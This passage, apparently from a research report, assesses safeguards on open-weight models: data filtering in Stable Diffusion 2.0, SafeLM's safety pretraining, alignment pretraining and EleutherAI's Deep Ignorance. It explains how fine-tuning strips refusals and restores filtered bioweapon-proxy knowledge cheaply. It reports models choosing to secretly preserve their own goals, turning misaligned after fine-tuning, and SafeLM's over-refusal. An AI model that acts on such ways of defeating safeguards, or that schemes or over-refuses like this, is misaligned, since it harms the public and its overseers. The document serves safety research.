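Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns a written request into numbers that guide the picture. Earlier versions used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on data it never disclosed. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced a replacement, OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed with the company's support and trained on public data. Developers could therefore check what OpenCLIP had learned from and might later let artists opt out.

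The change broke many of the prompts that users relied on. Adding the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, a popular way to get detailed pictures, stopped working. Celebrities also became harder to depict. Some users assumed that Stability AI had removed artists' work from the training data, but Mostaque denied this. He said that OpenAI's data contained many celebrities and artists while LAION's did not, so the new encoder hadn't learned to connect their names with pictures. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, also attributes these losses to the way the model encodes text, and attributes the loss of sexual images to the filter.

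The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* called the encoder the most important change in the release. It reported that users were angriest about losing artists' names. It also claimed that Stability AI had deleted the names from the image labels, which conflicts with Mostaque's account. Willison's *29th November 2022* (2022) described 2.0 as a very different model that rewarded new techniques, such as listing what the picture should leave out. So even users with no interest in sexual images had several reasons to prefer version 1.5.

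Version 2.1 loosened the filter but kept the new encoder, which gives a rough way to separate the two causes. If the filter had been the main obstacle, builders should have returned, but few seem to have done so. The test is weak, though, because many users had already made up their minds and the filter still removed the most explicit images.

### How many builders used version 2

Kamachee and colleagues counted derivatives of three generations of Stable Diffusion on the main site for sharing image models. They reported the number of sexual models and the ratio of sexual to ordinary ones. Dividing the number of sexual models by that ratio gives a rough number of ordinary models.

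| Version | Sexual models | Ordinary models (calculated) | Sexual models per ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | 37,075 | about 75,700 | 0.49 |
| 2.x (2022) | 186 | about 930 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (2023) | 19,015 | about 27,600 | 0.69 |

Searches for sexual images showed the same pattern, with at least 179,000 results for 1.x, at least 300,000 for SDXL and only 128 for 2.x. Kamachee and colleagues call this an empirical success for data filtering, but note that changes in architecture or community taste may also have contributed.

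The ordinary models suggest that these other causes mattered a great deal. The number of sexual models is the number of ordinary models times the ratio between them:

S = N × q

Between Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x, the number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200. The number of ordinary models fell by a factor of about 81, while the number of sexual models per ordinary model fell by a factor of only 2.5. Most of the drop in sexual derivatives therefore came with a general lack of interest in version 2.

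The two factors aren't fully independent. Some people make both kinds of model, and others choose whichever base has the most tools and tutorials, so losing the first group could have driven away some of the second. The filter also damaged ordinary pictures of people. For both reasons, the filter may explain more of the fall in N than the formula implies, though the new encoder would also have reduced N.

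The overall effect on derivatives was tiny. Version 2 accounts for about 0.7% of the models in the table, and about 83% of its derivatives were not sexual, compared with 67% for 1.x. If every version 2 builder would otherwise have used 1.x, the earlier formula for prevalence gives a gain of 0.007 × (0.83 − 0.67), or roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Even this may be too high, because builders who wanted to make sexual models had good reason to use 1.x instead.

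Stability AI dropped the filter in its next major model, SDXL, released in July 2023. The company gave no details about sexual material in the training data, but Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people used SDXL that the company had gone back to training on such material. SDXL also brought back OpenAI's encoder, alongside a newer version of OpenCLIP. Because it reversed both changes that had annoyed users, its popularity can't show which one mattered more.

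### Why version 1.5 lasted

Version 1.5 was still popular more than two years later. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that it had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face in early 2025, compared with 1.1 million for the most popular version of Flux, a newer open image generator from Black Forest Labs. Version 2 was not among the two most downloaded Stable Diffusion models, which were 1.5 and SDXL.

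Stable Diffusion 1.5 also appears in Longpre and colleagues' ranking of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. A model page called "stable-diffusion-v1-5" had 2.4% of the downloads in this group, second only to DeepSeek-R1 with 2.8%, and an "archive" page had another 1.1%. The ranking uses the date a page was created, not the date the model was trained, so these must be new copies of the 2022 model.

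Because version 1.5 was uploaded again on new pages, it also counted as new under the one-year limit that Longpre and colleagues used to screen out automated downloads. Some of its 2.4% may therefore come from automated software. Still, Hawkins and colleagues counted 4.4 million monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion derivatives on Hugging Face, which suggests that many people were still using Stable Diffusion models.

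Adapters helped to keep version 1.5 in use. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Lurks Within?* that a user has to load an adapter together with its base model. An adapter for version 1.5 is about 25 megabytes, while the model is about 5 gigabytes. Every popular adapter therefore gives people another reason to download the base model it was made for. Adapters for 1.5 didn't work with version 2, so users who switched had to give up a growing library of styles and characters.

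Most builders of the language models described earlier left Llama within about 18 months, but builders of image models stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 because they had built so much on it and because the first replacement was worse at what many of them wanted. Default effects are weak when people have strong preferences, and these users could see at once that their favourite prompts had stopped working.

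### Deepfakes and the choice of base model

A new base model can still change how much misuse there is after unfiltered models are available, although Stability AI's retreat might suggest that a developer can do little by then. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of identifiable people, are an example. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models labelled as depicting celebrities on the main sharing site, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the people depicted weren't celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

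The team then checked 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand. About 29% of the Flux derivatives were for making deepfakes, compared with 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion derivatives, and 96% of the deepfake models depicted women. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and by December builders had made 1,271 deepfake models from it, compared with 810 from the whole Stable Diffusion family. Uploads of celebrity models of all kinds also jumped in the month Flux came out.

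Hawkins and colleagues think Flux's better image quality and the low cost of adapting it drove the increase. Timing may explain part of the difference between the two families, since all the Flux derivatives were made when adapters were already popular. The study also groups all versions of Stable Diffusion together, so it can't show whether builders made fewer deepfakes from version 2. It supports the claim that a developer's choice of what to release affects misuse, but it doesn't show that filtering in particular does.

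Filtering sexual images out of the training data wouldn't stop every deepfake. A model trained without them can still learn a person's face through an adapter, and many deepfakes aren't sexual. But to make a sexual deepfake, a model must be able to produce both the person's likeness and sexual content. If the base model can't produce sexual content, someone has to add that ability. Hawkins and colleagues suggest heavier filtering before pretraining, but warn that its effect is limited when fine-tuning is this easy.

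### Ten video generators

Kamachee and colleagues ask whether developers of video generators are repeating the history of image generators. Photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse are already a serious problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported about 265 times as many of these videos in 2025 as in 2024, although such a large increase implies that the 2024 number was small.

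The team selected ten families of open-weight video generators, each with more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. It then counted the ordinary and sexual listings on the main sharing site, and on an archive of that site, that mentioned each family. Alibaba's Wan 2.x had 41% of the ordinary listings and 62% of the sexual ones. Genmo's Mochi 1 had 14% of the ordinary listings but 0.7% of the sexual ones.

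The developers' own reports don't support filtering as the explanation for the gap. Alibaba says in one sentence of its report that it used scores to filter inappropriate content from all of Wan's training data. Genmo doesn't mention filtering sexual material in its documentation for Mochi. Nobody can tell from what they published whether Alibaba filtered badly or Genmo filtered well without reporting it. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and got one short reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had done some filtering but gave no details.

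Wan's popularity explains much of its share of sexual listings. If people used every model for sexual content at the same rate, Wan would have 41% of the sexual listings, the same as its share of ordinary ones. That is two-thirds of its actual share. Among finished videos on the sharing site, Wan had 91% of the ordinary ones and 94% of the sexual ones. On Reddit, however, its share of sexual posts was two and a half times its share of ordinary ones. Another model family varied even more. Its share of sexual listings on the sharing site was more than twice its share of ordinary ones, but on Reddit its share of sexual posts was only a twenty-fifth of its share of ordinary ones.

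Popularity can't explain Mochi's result, since its sexual share was about a twentieth of its ordinary share on both the sharing site and Reddit. The search term may explain some of it, because "mochi" is also a Japanese rice cake and some of the ordinary listings may have had nothing to do with the model. Mochi may also be worse at generating realistic people or harder to adapt. Kamachee and colleagues didn't compare the ten models on quality, so their figures can't be used to test this. They also say that poor reporting prevented them from linking safeguards directly to harm.

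The reports show that filtering hasn't become standard practice. Of the ten developers, only Alibaba and the makers of CogVideoX said they had filtered sexual material, and none reported testing how its model behaved after someone fine-tuned it to produce such material. Stability AI would be the developer most likely to follow a norm set by its own version 2.0, but it doesn't seem to have kept the practice. It doesn't mention filtering for either of its two video families, although their licences forbid sexual images made without consent. The team read only English-language reports, so it may have missed some details from Chinese developers.

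Legal pressure may do more to increase filtering than the example of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did. Since April 2025, an Arkansas law has allowed the state's attorney general to sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Laws like this will make it harder to credit any later increase in filtering to another developer's example, as the EU's AI Act does for documentation.

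### Whether friction reduces harm

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a safeguard such as filtering can reduce harm without stopping everyone. They are answering a common objection, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that filtering achieves nothing once unfiltered models are available. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with few technical skills, and an extra obstacle may be enough to put them off. They compare this with online piracy. Anyone who tries hard can still find pirated films, but one analysis found that removing links to them from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

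The comparison works better for websites than for base models. When a search engine hides a link, everyone who wants the film has to look harder, but when a developer filters a base model, only the first builder has to add the missing ability. If that builder publishes the result, a teenager can use it as easily as an unfiltered model. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 accounts had uploaded all 34,439 celebrity models, and one account had uploaded 975 of them. A small number of skilled people thus supplied millions of downloads, and they are the least likely to give up because a model needs more training.

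How hard it is for ordinary users to get harmful models therefore depends on model-sharing sites as well as developers. In May 2025 the main sharing site banned models of real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Some users then moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to another site, which was slow to take them down. Filtering and moderation together should work better than either alone, because filtering makes harmful derivatives harder to build and moderation makes them harder to find.

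Developers could also make the missing ability harder to restore. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method that removes sexual content from an image model after training and that withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on such content. The model could still learn from harmless images. If independent testers confirm the result, builders would keep the flexibility they want, and the safeguard would be harder to undo. Language-model developers face a similar question about dangerous knowledge, though few ordinary builders want that knowledge.

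The record of version 2 doesn't show how much it helps to make sexual material harder to generate. Only 186 sexual derivatives appeared, although anyone was free to train the material back in. But builders who wanted it could more easily keep using version 1.5, so the low count shows only that people avoided the extra work of retraining. They may have made just as many sexual images overall. A filtered model would do more to reduce the total if its unfiltered rivals were clearly worse, because people who refused to switch would then have to accept lower quality.

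A stronger argument from Kamachee and colleagues is that the first widely available models shape what users expect and what others build. LAION released its dataset in March 2022, researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024. People still use models trained on the original. Stability AI's filter likewise came three months after the first release, when users already had an unfiltered model they liked. Builders on the main sharing site made more than 110,000 derivatives of version 1 but only about 1,100 of version 2. A filtered first version might have been less popular, but it would have had no older Stable Diffusion to compete with.

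## SafeLM and what survives ordinary fine-tuning

Builders avoided Stable Diffusion 2.0 partly because they noticed what was missing from it. Larkdesk is more likely to lose a safety property without noticing, by training a model on harmless conversations about sofas. SafeLM is an attempt to create refusals that outlast this kind of training. In the main test, the method roughly halved the rate at which the fine-tuned model complied with harmful requests. Combined with a change to how the model generates text, it cut the rate by more than three-quarters, but a builder with no interest in safety is unlikely to make that change.

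### How the developers built SafeLM

Maini and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, began by scoring web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini labelled a sample. A Qwen model and a small classifier trained on those labels then scored the rest, and the team kept the higher of the two scores. They had also tried Llama models but found them too cautious. One gave an article about robotic sunglasses a 4 for "potential radiation exposure".

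Text that scored 0 stayed unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 to keep the facts but explain the harm, in formats including podcasts and classroom lectures. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

The team turned the worst text, scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines and explains why. It then rewrote these dialogues as articles with moral lessons, so that the model would also be trained on these principles outside conversation.

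Finally, the team inserted a special marker at random points in harmful passages, and never in safe ones. The model learns to expect the marker near harmful text, and a program called SafeBeam uses that expectation while the model writes. SafeBeam keeps several partial answers at once and calculates a risk for each partial answer y:

h(y) = p(the marker comes next | y)

It discards the half with the highest risk and continues with the most probable of the others.

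### Results after maths training

For comparison, Maini and colleagues trained a standard model of the same design on unmodified text. Before instruction training, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and SafeLM completed 11%. Both then received ordinary instruction training that included examples of refusals. Maini and colleagues describe the resulting rates as near zero for every model. They also say that the standard model's rate later almost quadrupled to 38.8%, which implies that it had been about 10%, not near zero.

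The increase came from one round of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of harmless school maths problems. The table shows how often each version complied with harmful requests afterwards, along with its average score on nine tests of general ability where the team reports one.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after maths training | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
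| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% | – |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With markers and SafeBeam added | 8.4% | – |

The paper's headline result of 8.4% depends on SafeBeam, a separate program that, like filters, builders leave behind when they download a model. If Larkdesk ran its chatbot in standard software, the figure to use would be 20%.

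Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse than training on all the text. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason in *Beyond Safe Data*. They tested it on small models trained on invented facts about drugs. A statement that a drug causes heart failure is a useful warning, but a model can reverse it to tell someone how to cause heart failure. Even after the team removed every example of such reversed answers, harmless fine-tuning left the model giving them to 43% of harmful requests. Removing all mention of harmful outcomes nearly eliminated the problem but cut accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

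The timing of the safety data also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of SafeLM's developers, varied when the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons first appeared. With standard software, refusals survived maths training best when the model first read only safe text for about 20% of pretraining, but with SafeBeam, including everything from the start worked better. A developer who expects builders to use standard software should probably wait a little before adding this material. However, the models that started later also saw less of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity.

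### The cost to usefulness

SafeLM's average general ability was almost the same as the standard model's. Its maths score fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, but neither model could do much maths. The developers found no extra refusals on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, though elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge a modest increase in unnecessary refusals.

Li and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared SafeLM with a similar model of their own. SafeLM scored 13% on a test of following precise instructions, and their model scored 27%. They attribute SafeLM's lower score to severe over-refusal. That explanation seems incomplete to me, because the gap was much smaller on ordinary requests, where they rated SafeLM helpful 89% of the time and their own model 94%. The two models had also learned to follow instructions from different data, which could explain part of the difference.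 Larkdesk would notice a chatbot that often failed to follow its instructions and would probably choose another.

### What harmless fine-tuning usually does

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful answers on average. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues examined how much such results depend on chance. They removed any questions about safety from the same two collections, then fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on them. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which determine chance details of training, and saved 150 versions of the models along the way.

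In every case, fine-tuning made the models comply with more of the 440 unsafe requests, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Raising the temperature (how randomly a model chooses its words) from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama's average compliance but had no clear effect on the Mistral.

Fraser and colleagues call both models instruction-tuned, but they link to the versions from before instruction training. If they tested those versions, the models would have refused few requests even before fine-tuning. The study would then be better evidence of how much safety scores vary than of how much safety a model loses when a builder fine-tunes it.

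A spread of nine points is larger than the gain from adding either refusals or moral lessons to SafeLM's training data. Refusals lowered the rate by 8.5 points and moral lessons by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues credit the lessons with the largest gain. Either drop could be partly luck if each version was trained only once. The combined drop from 38.8% to 20.0% is harder to attribute to chance, although the two studies used different models and tests.

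Fine-tuning for a narrow task has less predictable effects. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) trained five models on four tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and judging whether a film review is positive. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Training on news sorting raised it by roughly 20 points in a small Qwen model but lowered it by about 3 in GLM-4-9B. Han and Takahashi found a similar mix of safety losses and gains when they tested published derivatives.

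Larkdesk's chatbot could also pass a safety test early in fine-tuning and still lose most of its safety by the end. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. The model's score on an automatic safety measure fell slowly from about 5 to 4 while its weights were changing fastest, then dropped below 1 as the changes slowed.

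### Safety data that lasts longer

How long refusals survive fine-tuning depends partly on the examples used to teach them. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama 2 on different sets of safety examples. Some sets closely resembled the data later used for fine-tuning, while others were as different from it as possible. The team measured resemblance by comparing a model's internal representations of the examples.

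Each copy that received 5,000 safety examples began with a harmfulness score of about 7%. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the score rose to 44.7% for the copy with similar safety data and 39.7% for the copy with dissimilar data. After fine-tuning on summaries of chat messages, the scores were 39.0% and 35.7%. The team suggests that training on similar material easily overwrites refusals learned from a narrow range of examples.

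The paper's headline difference of 10.33 points comes from runs where the team also mixed new safety examples into the Alpaca data. Adding these examples helped more than the choice of original safety data. For the copy with dissimilar data, adding safety examples equal to 3% of the fine-tuning data reduced the score from 39.7% to 17.3%. Using all of the roughly 7,700 original examples also lowered the score, to 32.3% without any new ones.

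A base model's developer can't know what every builder will train it on, but can include many safety examples in varied forms and test before release whether their effect survives fine-tuning on popular datasets. SafeLM's training data already has some variety, with dialogues, lectures and articles, though its developers didn't test the effect of variety separately. The developer could also publish a small set of safety examples for builders to mix into their own data. Larkdesk would need about 600 to go with its 20,000 conversations, and fine-tuning software could add them by default.

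Hsiung and colleagues recommend keeping the original safety data private so that attackers can't look for similar material. This conflicts with the hope that other developers will copy the method. A developer mainly worried about fine-tuning weakening safety by accident has more reason to publish the data, because builders could then check how closely their own data resembles it.

Fraser and colleagues found that unfamiliar answers also do more damage. The Llama lost far less safety when they fine-tuned it on its own answers than on human answers to the same questions. This is consistent with Hsiung's result, because Fraser compared the new data with what the model would already write, while Hsiung compared it with the safety data. Fraser's result suggests that Larkdesk could have the model redraft the old replies to customers in its own words, then correct any mistakes before using them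 for training.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

SafeLM's developers tested whether people could get the model to help with something harmful, while Geodesic Research studied whether a model would choose to act badly itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. They then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the AI's own goals.

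The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. The team had written these documents to match the questions, but the effect was just as strong on a separate set of questions with no matching documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

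Much of the difference survived post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless after post-training, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%. The team then fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and these rates hardly changed. However, the models had seen the multiple-choice questions earlier in training, and familiar material seems to do less damage, so fine-tuning on new conversations would be a harder test.

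The protection failed completely when the team fine-tuned the models on conversations containing subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice. All of them became misaligned on unrelated questions. One model had been trained on text about well-behaved AIs and then fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it recommended "absolute censorship". Larkdesk should therefore check its old conversations for reckless advice, such as saying it's fine to leave a tall wardrobe unattached to the wall. A few such replies would probably do less damage than a dataset made up entirely of them.

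This method slightly reduced general ability, lowering the average score on seven tests from 49% to 45%. The drop was only two points when the team added the documents near the end of pretraining. Adding them in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as including them throughout, so another developer could try the method on an existing base model. That makes it easier to copy than SafeLM's method, which involves rewriting a large share of the training data and pretraining from the start. The evidence is limited to two-option questions and fairly small models, which may behave differently from large models acting over many steps.

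### What Larkdesk would inherit

If Larkdesk built its chatbot on SafeLM without thinking about safety, the chatbot would probably help with harmful requests less often than one built on a standard model. In the maths test, it was about half as often. Larkdesk would get the further benefit of SafeBeam only if it installed the program. The chatbot might also refuse harmless questions about bedbugs.

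Fine-tuning on customer conversations could weaken SafeLM's refusals more than fine-tuning on maths problems did. SafeLM learned to refuse partly from dialogues between a user and an assistant. Larkdesk's data has the same form, but its staff nearly always agree to help. Hsiung's results suggest that this similarity could make the refusals easier to overwrite. A better test of SafeLM would use customer service, translation and other common tasks, with several seeds for each.

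The maths result also can't provide a retention rate, because the rate would depend on which derivatives count as safe. A derivative that complied with 20% of harmful requests would count if the limit were 25%, but not if it were 10%.

A builder could still remove the refusals deliberately. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful examples, it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and with more than 60% even when they used SafeBeam. Their own method, which inserts short safety judgments throughout the pretraining text, kept compliance near zero after harmless maths training, but only when they mixed in about 30 of the model's earlier training examples and changed the format of its prompts. Without those measures, compliance rose to 20.75%, and the developer of an open-weight model can't make builders use them.

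SafeLM's safety training does not limit what the model knows. Its rewriting of training data deliberately keeps factual content, so a builder who removed the model's refusals could still use any dangerous knowledge it had learned.

### Who has used SafeLM

Maini and colleagues at one point offered the classifier and two of the datasets on the project's website but told visitors to "Stay Tuned!" for the models. Anyone can now download *safelm 1.7b*, which has no instruction training, and *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* from the Hugging Face account of the research group, locuslab.

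There is little sign that builders have adopted the SafeLM models. Mixpeek's *safelm-1.7b-heretic* page lists a derivative that another user made from the instruction-tuned version. Its name and its "harmful behaviors" dataset tag suggest that the user was trying to remove SafeLM's refusals. A Hugging Face page, *safeLM Pretrain LF*, repeats the original model card, so it may be a copy. One identifiable derivative doesn't establish how widely SafeLM is used, but builders release far more derivatives of Qwen than that every day.

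SafeLM's developers built it mainly to test their method. They trained it on 600 billion tokens, a twenty-fifth as many as Apertus, so it was never likely to compete with Qwen on ability.

SafeLM's influence on research is easier to trace. Sam and colleagues, who include several of SafeLM's developers, reused its datasets. Li and colleagues, who work at a different university, used SafeLM as a comparison and tested its safety classifier, but chose one from Qwen for their own method. In June 2026 they called SafeLM the only publicly available safety-pretrained model. That is true only if safety is defined narrowly, because Geodesic had already released models pretrained for good behaviour. Still, more than a year after Maini and colleagues published the recipe, Li's team knew of no other developer that had released a similarly built model.

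## Deep Ignorance and the removal of dangerous knowledge from training data

SafeLM's developers kept the facts in their training data and taught the model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, released in August 2025, EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford instead removed text related to biological threats before training, and did not teach the main models to refuse. The models still lacked this knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless data, which removed the other safeguards in the study. But they could use information that someone put in the prompt, and a determined person could teach them some of the missing material with about $50 of computing.

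### Why EleutherAI filtered the data

In 2025 several AI companies warned that their models might soon help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as high-risk in biology as a precaution. Both companies could block dangerous requests on their own services. Open-weight models lack that protection, so EleutherAI tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data.

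Deep Ignorance studies "proxy" knowledge, which is harmless in itself but which someone would need before attempting anything dangerous. This let the researchers publish their tests and results, but it also means the scores don't directly measure whether a model could help make a weapon.

### How the two-stage filter works

The first stage is a keyword search. A Llama model picked out about 6,000 key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the proxy topics. A simple program then searched more than 400 million documents for them. About 92% contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.

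In the second stage, a small classifier called ModernBERT processes the flagged documents and removes those it classifies as about the proxy topics rather than ordinary biology. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. Because it processes only the flagged documents, it used about 0.83% as much computing as training the language model.

EleutherAI compared two main versions of the filter. The strong version skips the classifier and removes every document flagged by the keyword search, which came to 8.4% of the pretraining data and 9.4% of the data for a short final stage with more scientific text. The weak version differs only in the final stage, where it uses the classifier. It removed 5.0% of the data in that stage, because the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. Both models were trained on data filtered by keywords alone for the first 500 billion of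 their 550 billion tokens, so the headline results are due more to the crude keyword search than to the classifier.

The matched models, filtered and unfiltered, all have 6.9 billion parameters and the same design and training settings. The filtered ones were trained more than once on a little of their data to reach the same number of tokens.

### What the filtered models knew

EleutherAI tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about the proxy topics. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. Guessing scores 25% on either version. The table's figures come from EleutherAI's model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*.

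| Model | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

The filtered models scored close to chance only on the harder version of the test. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored about halfway between chance and the unfiltered model, though some of their margin above chance may reflect skill at guessing.

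Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering makes a model better.

The last row shows a model with a safeguard added after pretraining, which combines circuit breaking with a form of adversarial training. Circuit breaking trains a model to disrupt its own processing when a dangerous topic comes up. The model in this row did better than the filtered ones on multiple choice, so the case for filtering depends on what happens when someone trains the models further.

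Anthropic published a similar study in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained matched pairs of models. They measured how much of the above-chance score disappeared:

share removed = (unfiltered score − filtered score) ÷ (unfiltered score − chance)

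Anthropic's filter lowered the score on harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or 33%. By the same formula, EleutherAI's weak filter removed 50% on multiple choice and 84% on the harder version. The two studies used different questions and models, and Anthropic doesn't disclose its models' size, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic found no significant loss on its tests of harmless abilities and left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

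Anthropic's team also found that test scores can be a poor guide to how well a filter works. A larger Claude model was the best of its classifiers at sorting artificial test documents, but when the researchers added it as a second check on real training data, the trained model's harmful knowledge went up slightly. A developer copying the method would therefore need to train and test models to find out whether a filter works, which costs far more than running the filter.

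### Why missing knowledge outlasts refusals

EleutherAI begins its paper with a 2023 finding that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" of new behaviour around abilities that stay intact. Refusal training probably works this way. The model still stores the dangerous facts and has only learned to respond differently to certain requests, so any later training that disturbs those responses can expose the facts again. If the model never learned the facts, someone has to find them and teach them to it.

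The fine-tuning tests fit this explanation. When the team trained the models further on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' proxy scores did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Fine-tuning Larkdesk's chatbot on conversations about late sofa deliveries should likewise not teach it virology, because those conversations contain none.

A company that fine-tuned the model on virology papers for legitimate research would put some of the removed knowledge back, and might then publish the result. Nearly all derivatives built for fields that don't need this knowledge would probably still lack it, but most of those built for the few fields that do need it would probably regain it. An average across all derivatives would hide this difference, and the derivatives that regained the knowledge would be the most useful to someone planning harm.

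The team also attacked its models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the kind of papers that the test questions came from. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one, while the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. EleutherAI puts the advantage of filtering over earlier safeguards at more than tenfold.

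Adding false information did not help. The team had Claude rewrite the removed papers with errors and mixed the altered versions into the final stage of training. This slowed later relearning slightly at best, and often raised the proxy scores. EleutherAI suspects that even incorrect biology made the models better at guessing.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier tests but not in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of EleutherAI's attacks needed about ten hours on a single high-end chip, or $50. They slightly overstate the result when they describe this as enough to reverse the safeguard, since the filtered models had not fully caught up, but the cost of computing clearly won't stop anyone.

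EleutherAI responds that the main obstacle to retraining may be obtaining the data. WMDP's datasets and tests are harmless proxies, yet they cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to collect. EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody knows how much protection this gives. As with deepfake models, the protection would also last only until one skilled person published a retrained version.

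Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the filtered data is easy to get. They trained protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting those proteins but hardly affected their predictions for others. Retraining on the missing sequences restored performance on the main tests at every size. Larger models cost more to retrain, but even the largest needed only about $80 of computing. A filter on public data therefore mainly deters people who lack the skill to fine-tune a model.

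### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

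In 2025 the team replied that anyone who can find the text can read it without a model's help. Kyle O'Brien, the paper's lead author, has since changed position. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (autumn 2026), O'Brien wrote that this argument relied too much on the chatbots of the time. AI agents now greatly help even people who could do the work themselves, as O'Brien, a programmer, finds with Claude. O'Brien worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering" and that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution.

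That worry matters for the hope of setting an example, because filtering is the easiest part of *Deep Ignorance* to copy and advertise. A developer could filter its training data, claim its model is safe, and neglect research into the harder problem of stopping a model from reasoning about dangerous material that somebody gives it.

### Which topics a filter can remove

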